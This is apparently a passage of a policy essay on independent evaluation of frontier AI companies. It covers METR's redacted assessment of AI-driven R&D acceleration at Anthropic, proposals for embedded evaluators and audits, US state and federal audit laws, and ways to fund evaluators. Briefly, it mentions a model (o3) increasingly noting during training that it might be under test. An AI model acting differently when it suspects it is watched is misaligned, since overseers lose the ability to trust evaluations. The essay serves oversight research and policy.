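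The terms of publication changed within weeks. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers what Anthropic's August report said about misaligned models. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new access began. They saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

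Two METR documents published on November 5 were subject to newer rules. Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR had the right to say whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. This is an improvement because readers need to know about redactions to take them into account.

### The redactions of November 2026

The more important of the two documents was a test of how much that improvement mattered. METR had investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. So they started before Amodei's public commitment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which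 METR used mostly to analyze data.

METR called its access to internal data unprecedented (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic showed METR measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, the benchmark scores of internal models, its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

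METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving competitors confidential details that would speed up their work. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked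 it to remove.

Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because if fast, AI-driven research is dangerous, telling every other developer how to do it could increase the danger. But the evidence of how quickly a company is improving its models consists largely of trade secrets. A rule that allows redaction of commercially sensitive information can therefore remove most of that evidence, even if no one abuses the rule.

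Readers could still examine the public part of the case, which relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

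All these estimates are above 1, so the published evidence supports some acceleration. It supports a doubling much less strongly, and readers can't properly check METR's judgment that AI caused most of the change. They also can't check the finding about bottlenecks because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis.

Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence as well as its honesty. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together, so other experts might have read it differently.

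Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to suppress criticism. In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor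 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public statement was not false, and no outsider with only the public report could have seen how close the private estimate was. This is probably the best argument so far for giving evaluators deep access, even if they can't publish most of what they see.

The redactions started an argument about who else should see the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a clumsy substitute for an acquirer. If a regulator or a sufficiently independent board routinely received the full report, someone with the power to act would know what METR knew, and redactions in the public version would do less harm.

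### How embedded assessment differs from embedded IV&V

Embedded IV&V uses the developer's own employees, while embedded evaluators work for someone else, even if they sit in the developer's offices. The table compares who makes each decision that managerial independence is supposed to protect.

| Decision | Embedded IV&V | The first embedded assessments | The GovAI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The programmers' managers decide | The developer agrees to a narrow scope | At least three areas, plus other information unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse |
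| Which techniques to use | Checkers use the programmers' checklists | Evaluators choose, within the access they have | Evaluators choose, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| When to do the work | At the developer's own reviews | The developer agrees to each visit | Continuously, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes |
| Which problems to pursue | Managers can overrule the checkers | Evaluators choose, but may lack the time or data to follow up | Evaluators choose, and can ask for more access |
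| What others learn | Findings go to the programmers' managers | The developer gets everything and can redact the public version | The developer can make only narrow redactions, and unresolved concerns go to the board |

Having outside employers made the most difference to which techniques the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could use and which problems they could raise. They could attack a safeguard in ways its designers had not considered, and no manager at either company could order them to drop a concern. On timing, the first assessments were arguably weaker than embedded IV&V, because the evaluators left after days or weeks and could not see what happened next, whereas an embedded checker attends every review and sees every change.

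A standing team would fix that. It would resemble IEEE's integrated form of IV&V, with close daily contact but separate managers and budgets.

### Two proposals for stronger terms

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine whether a company's monitors catch harmful behavior by its internal agents, whether its restrictions on those agents hold, and whether its models remain aligned during training and use. Evaluators would test systems directly, question staff and read internal records, so they could check each source against the others. For instance, an engineer might know that a safeguard doesn't work as documented.

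Access during training matters because a bad tendency can appear partway through and then become invisible. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't follow such changes or look for the training data that caused them.

Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but it can end before important questions are answered, and its findings go out of date as the company changes its systems. They would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap. They also consider unannounced visits, like those food inspectors make, which give a company no time to prepare. But the company would have to arrange security and access at short notice, and might have to pause a large training run.

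They propose a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it would adopt and by when, and explain why it had rejected the others.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public was told that the assessment had happened. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. They rightly recommend against letting developers block publication, since a company would be most likely to do so when the findings were worst.

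METR's November report meets much of this standard. METR kept control of its conclusions and told readers how much the redactions mattered. But the redactions removed most of the important evidence from what readers could see, so defining what a developer may redact isn't enough unless someone outside the company can read the redacted material.

The escalation proposal partly provides such a reader. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues would add this last step later, because it would be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary. Until then, evaluators would have no further recourse if the board ignored a warning, unless they could report serious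 dangers to the authorities as whistleblowers.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is more ambitious. It proposes audits of the whole company, including its security, computing power and decision-making. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more nonpublic information and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels.

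METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had some of the depth of the second level, because METR could compare public claims with private data. But it addressed only a few questions and depended on the data Anthropic chose to provide.

The paper also usefully suggests that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If a company replaced the system that monitors its agents, for example, it could no longer cite an audit of the old one. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

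The paper proposes a new nonprofit to oversee auditors, modeled on the board that oversees auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This would discourage careless or deferential audits, but the nonprofit would have no power over developers, so it would not fill the role of the missing acquirer. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluation groups are among the paper's many authors, and their organizations could gain work from the system it proposes.

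### Objections to letting evaluators in

Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass people they like. The National Research Council had the same concern about embedded checkers on the Shuttle. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with the company, just as senior US bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. But rotation wastes the knowledge evaluators have built up, and few people can do this work in their place.

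It may be more practical for the evaluators' colleagues outside the company to review the findings, but confidentiality can hinder this too. After the first assessment at Anthropic, only some of METR's staff could see even a redacted report.

Letting more people see sensitive systems also gives thieves more people to target. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) says it limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Working at the developer's offices, on its computers, should also be safer than sending credentials and data over the internet.

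The same precautions help protect trade secrets, although evaluators working in a company's office will inevitably overhear things. Companies can keep evaluators away from unrelated work, restrict what notes they take out of the building, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

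Legal risk is harder to remove, because courts can order evaluators to hand over what they have learned, much as a US court made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them, which puts companies that agree at a disadvantage. Confidentiality agreements reduce that disadvantage, but only a requirement that applied to every developer would remove it.

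Developers also worry about delay, since their staff have to vet and supervise evaluators and answer their questions. But much of the testing can run on saved copies of a model while training continues, so it doesn't have to hold up a release. Missing a problem can cause even longer delays, as OpenAI found when the Hugging Face break-in "temporarily slowed model development" and set back its research.

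An evaluator might also find a good reason to delay a model's release. NASA can make a contractor wait when a check finds a serious problem, but METR can only recommend a delay, and the developer decides whether to wait.

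## Who should pay AI evaluators, and what do the laws require?

Financial independence can mean that an evaluator has no stake in the developer, so it owns no shares in the company and its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. The new AI laws are mostly about this kind of independence. It can also mean that someone other than the developer controls the evaluator's budget, which is what NASA's rule for IV&V is about.

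A good rule on evaluator independence would cover both who funds the evaluator and whether the evaluator or its staff have a financial stake in the result. Suppose a developer pays a firm $5 million a year to audit its safety practices. Even if the firm owns no shares in the developer and its fee doesn't depend on its findings, it could lose the next contract if its report is critical. Separate funding isn't enough by itself either, since a government could fund an evaluator whose staff own shares in the developer.

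### What the laws require

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

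Each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make a payment or its size depend on the audit's results. Kalkar and colleagues summarize the law as requiring "financially independent" auditors, but the company can still choose and pay any competent auditor that meets these conditions.

The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer presumably count, and the audit fee can't, because the law allows it. It is less clear whether selling the developer other services would give an auditor a forbidden interest, though those services can matter more than shares. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron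 while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The audit is fairly narrow. The auditor checks mainly whether the company has published a safety framework and followed it, and whether its internal controls support that. In NASA's terms, this is verification against a specification that the developer wrote. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may redact the auditor's report before sending it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

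California chose a voluntary system when Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), the outside assessors that several recent laws and bills describe. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the results. The market-rate condition is useful because an unusually high fee could reward leniency without formally depending on the results.

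The California agency must also consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company. This criterion is close to managerial independence but doesn't explicitly cover financial dependence. An IVO that earned most of its income from one developer might still qualify, although the agency could object under a more general clause about financial relationships that affect an IVO's judgment.

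No company in California has to hire an IVO. Some may choose to, because an audit that followed the state's standards will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Connecticut has approved a pilot program with up to five IVOs that gives verified companies some help in court. Virginia is only studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

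The federal government has no such law yet. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Kalkar and colleagues recorded no further progress as of October.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two levels of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit, under the same payment rule as in Illinois. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months.

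The bill would require a licensed IVO to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of its client, which is a stricter test than Illinois's. But Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that each developer would retain an IVO "of its choice". The bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest to regulators, who will have to decide how an organization that depends on AI developers' fees can be independent of the AI industry.

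In other respects, the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to NASA's standard. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, as the National Research Council wanted for the Shuttle's checkers. Commerce officials could read the unredacted report and order another assessment to check the findings. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

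The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that signs and complies is presumed to be meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Under the code, developers must find their own evaluators, and there is no separate budget to pay them.

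The table compares the American rules by who controls the choice of evaluator and the money.

| Rule | Is an evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Must the evaluator have no stake? | Must someone else control its budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an assessment | Partly: no payment based on results, and the IVO must manage other conflicts | No |
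| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, if Congress passes it | The developer | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Yes, if Congress passes it | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Yes, with details left to regulations | No |

### Does payment change what auditors report?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years.

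They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants, without warning the auditors, to repeat their measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

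Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit. Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The new system gave the regulator better information and also led plants to pollute less. Plants in the system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings varied between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

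The experiment can't show how much of this came from payment alone, because plants in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat the measurements has a reason to be honest even if the plant pays. A legislature that copied only the central fund might get a smaller improvement.

Applying the result to AI also requires some caution. A second engineer can measure pollution again and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check an evaluator's judgment about what a model would do in a new situation. Repeat checks are therefore less useful for AI, but removing the incentive to be lenient is more important, because a slightly generous judgment would be very hard to detect.

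Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen without these protections. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused to give a security the top grade, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the high ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages, and both the ratings and the securities collapsed with the housing market.

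The credit rating case is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment, because the agencies may also have misjudged how far house prices could fall. Nobody can test what ratings they would have given if someone else had paid them. But the case does raise a problem for the FRONTIER Act. Government designation of the rating agencies didn't stop banks from shopping among them, and developers could do the same if the Commerce Department licenses several IVOs and lets developers choose.

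King thinks competition will instead make IVOs better, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may also avoid IVOs known for being strict, and outsiders can't always tell the two motives apart. King's stronger argument is that an IVO could lose its license for biased or shoddy work. The bill would also let the department revoke a license if a model the IVO had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

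The threat of losing a license would work best if officials often checked the IVOs' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would allow such checks but wouldn't require random ones. It would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A merely careless IVO could lose its license but wouldn't have to pay the victims.

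### Who can cut the money?

The main ways of paying evaluators differ in who collects the money, who assigns the work and who can stop paying.

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who assigns the evaluator | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The evaluator, directly from the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, from donors | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | The donors |
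| Government institute | The government, through taxes | The institute, if the developer agrees | The government or legislature |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund, from companies and donors | The fund | Any company or donor that stops contributing |
| Compulsory pooled fund | A fund administrator, through a levy | The administrator | The legislature, or the body that approves the fund's budget |

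Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't risk losing that funding if they displease a developer, but donors can lose interest or change their priorities. Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's recent fundraising weakens the objection about size for the best-known evaluators, but few others could raise as much. Government institutes can be larger. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the UK institute's annual funding at £66 million, with more than 100 technical staff. With either kind of funding, evaluators still need the developer's permission.

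Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that AI companies would contribute to and an independent nonprofit would run. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company could no longer punish its evaluator by withholding the next fee. The company could still stop contributing, which would hurt every evaluator the fund pays.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta to add more money. Its members are therefore well protected from the company in the short term, but much less so when the trust needs more funding.

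Insurers could also pay evaluators. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so it has less reason than the developer to prefer a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes the idea seriously but recommends no particular payment model, because there is too little evidence about how well the alternatives work. Koivula and Tlaie explain that AI would be difficult to insure because the risks could be global, unlike those of a car accident, and because the law would need to specify clearly who was liable. An insurer whose liability was capped would also have little reason to pay for studying disasters whose losses would far exceed the cap.

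### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to pay into a common fund. Developers would have no say in who evaluates them. One body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign evaluations to IVOs and pay for them. Neither AI companies nor IVOs could help govern the administrator.

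Each interested IVO would bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that described the question, its methods and the evidence it needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator would choose one by rotation or competition. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

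The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as when the IVO delivered its evidence, without needing to see the findings. It would pay no more for a favorable report or for a longer list of failures. To prevent conflicts of interest like Arthur Andersen's, an IVO couldn't sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluated. Apollo's plan to sell monitoring tools to frontier AI companies might conflict with this rule if it also evaluated them.

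The law already requires fees of this kind in other industries. American public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help the Food and Drug Administration review their clinical trials. A company that dislikes a decision can't withhold either fee. Neither example is an exact match, because public companies still hire their own auditors, and government employees review the drug trials.

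The example levy below uses made-up companies and budgets. Its 0.05% rate comes from Koivula and Tlaie, who suggested it for a voluntary fund. They estimated it would cost each leading company about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large public company pays its financial auditors.

| Developer | Annual AI spending | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million |
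| C | $30 billion | $15 million |
| D | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $100 million |

Suppose the administrator spends $60 million of this on two evaluations of each developer per year, for a total of eight evaluations at an average of $7.5 million each. The other $40 million pays for administration, public reports, better test methods, training for new evaluators, and a reserve for repeat tests and urgent investigations. Kalkar and colleagues want neither the developers nor the original evaluators to be able to veto use of the reserve, since the original evaluators might not want their work repeated.

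Suppose an IVO writes a damaging report about developer A. If A had hired the IVO directly, A could give next year's $15 million of work to someone else. Under the levy, A still owes $50 million, and the administrator decides who gets the work. If the fund were voluntary, A could leave, and the fund would lose half its income.

If the levy depended only on spending and A cut its spending in half, the fund would lose $25 million a year, even if A's models had become more dangerous. The administrator could use the reserve for a while, but a better law would set the levy to cover the cost of the necessary evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues suggest basing fees partly on how many models a company has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess.

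Illinois already requires each large frontier developer to pay a share of what the state spends on administering its AI law, but the money goes to the state agency, not to the auditors. Legislators could extend the levy to cover audits and let the agency assign the auditors. The law would then govern who controls the auditors' funding, not only whether they have financial stakes in developers.

A fund can't solve access problems. If a developer withholds important data, even an IVO with guaranteed pay can reach only a weak conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with the power to settle access disputes. They also want IVOs to be able to report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

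### Objections

There may not be enough qualified evaluators to hire with this money. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the organizations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred specialist staff in total. If each evaluator in the example cost $400,000 a year, including computing and office costs, the $60 million would pay for 150 people, a large share of the field at that time. Most of them would have to come from those organizations or from the developers.

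A shortage of evaluators can also delay a legal requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to retain an IVO would start no earlier than a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. If no organization qualified, the duty would never begin. The European code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator creates a similar gap.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) reply that the expertise already exists in evaluation groups, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms, and that a legal requirement would create the market for it. Both support IVOs, and Freedman runs an organization that promotes them. Their argument is probably right for work such as checking a company's security controls or whether it follows its own rules. Fewer people can judge a model's propensities, and a new law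 can't quickly increase their number.

Training and testing evaluators would help. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories by mixing simulated cases into evaluators' normal work without telling them which are simulated. For AI, this could mean giving an evaluator a model with a deliberately planted fault. This would be the nearest equivalent to repeating a pollution measurement in Gujarat, and it would let the fund reward accuracy rather than any particular verdict.

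Cost is another complaint. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft of their bill in June 2026, some in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The levy would be small, at 50 cents for every $1,000 of AI spending in the example. The larger burden would be the staff time developers spent preparing documents, arranging secure access and answering questions, and possibly a delayed release.

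Even a modest audit could be a serious burden for a small company. A statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act on this point by saying that it covers only developers that spend heavily on AI. King agrees with having thresholds, but notes that the strictest review applies only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending limits. A company that spent $10 billion on research before selling anything would escape it. King would apply the review to any company that exceeded either limit.

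Licensing could also protect the first licensed evaluators from competition. They could help shape the standards, build relationships with officials and then benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. Illinois avoids this by not requiring a license, but it also has no official check on auditors before they start work. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly government report on barriers to entry and on how independent the IVOs really were. Congress or the Commerce Department would have to fix any problems identified in the report.

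Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to help new evaluators enter the market. They would also license each IVO for particular kinds of work, so a small group could qualify to test for one danger without auditing an entire company. The fund administrator would still have considerable power, and could favor familiar firms as easily as a developer could favor lenient ones. Choosing evaluators at random from qualified bidders, as in Gujarat, would reduce that power if there were enough bidders.

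Governments can also cut public funding, as the White House tried to do with NASA's program, and the same could happen to a government AI institute. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Even if Congress had passed the bill, it would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

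A levy is safer if the law lets the administrator collect and keep the money without waiting for an annual vote. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this, and suggest shielding the oversight body from political changes and government salary limits. They also want a public body to approve the fund's budget and fees. That is reasonable for a compulsory charge, but officials who wanted weaker evaluations could use this power to approve too little money. A legal minimum tied to the number of required evaluations would make this harder, because going below it would require changing the law.
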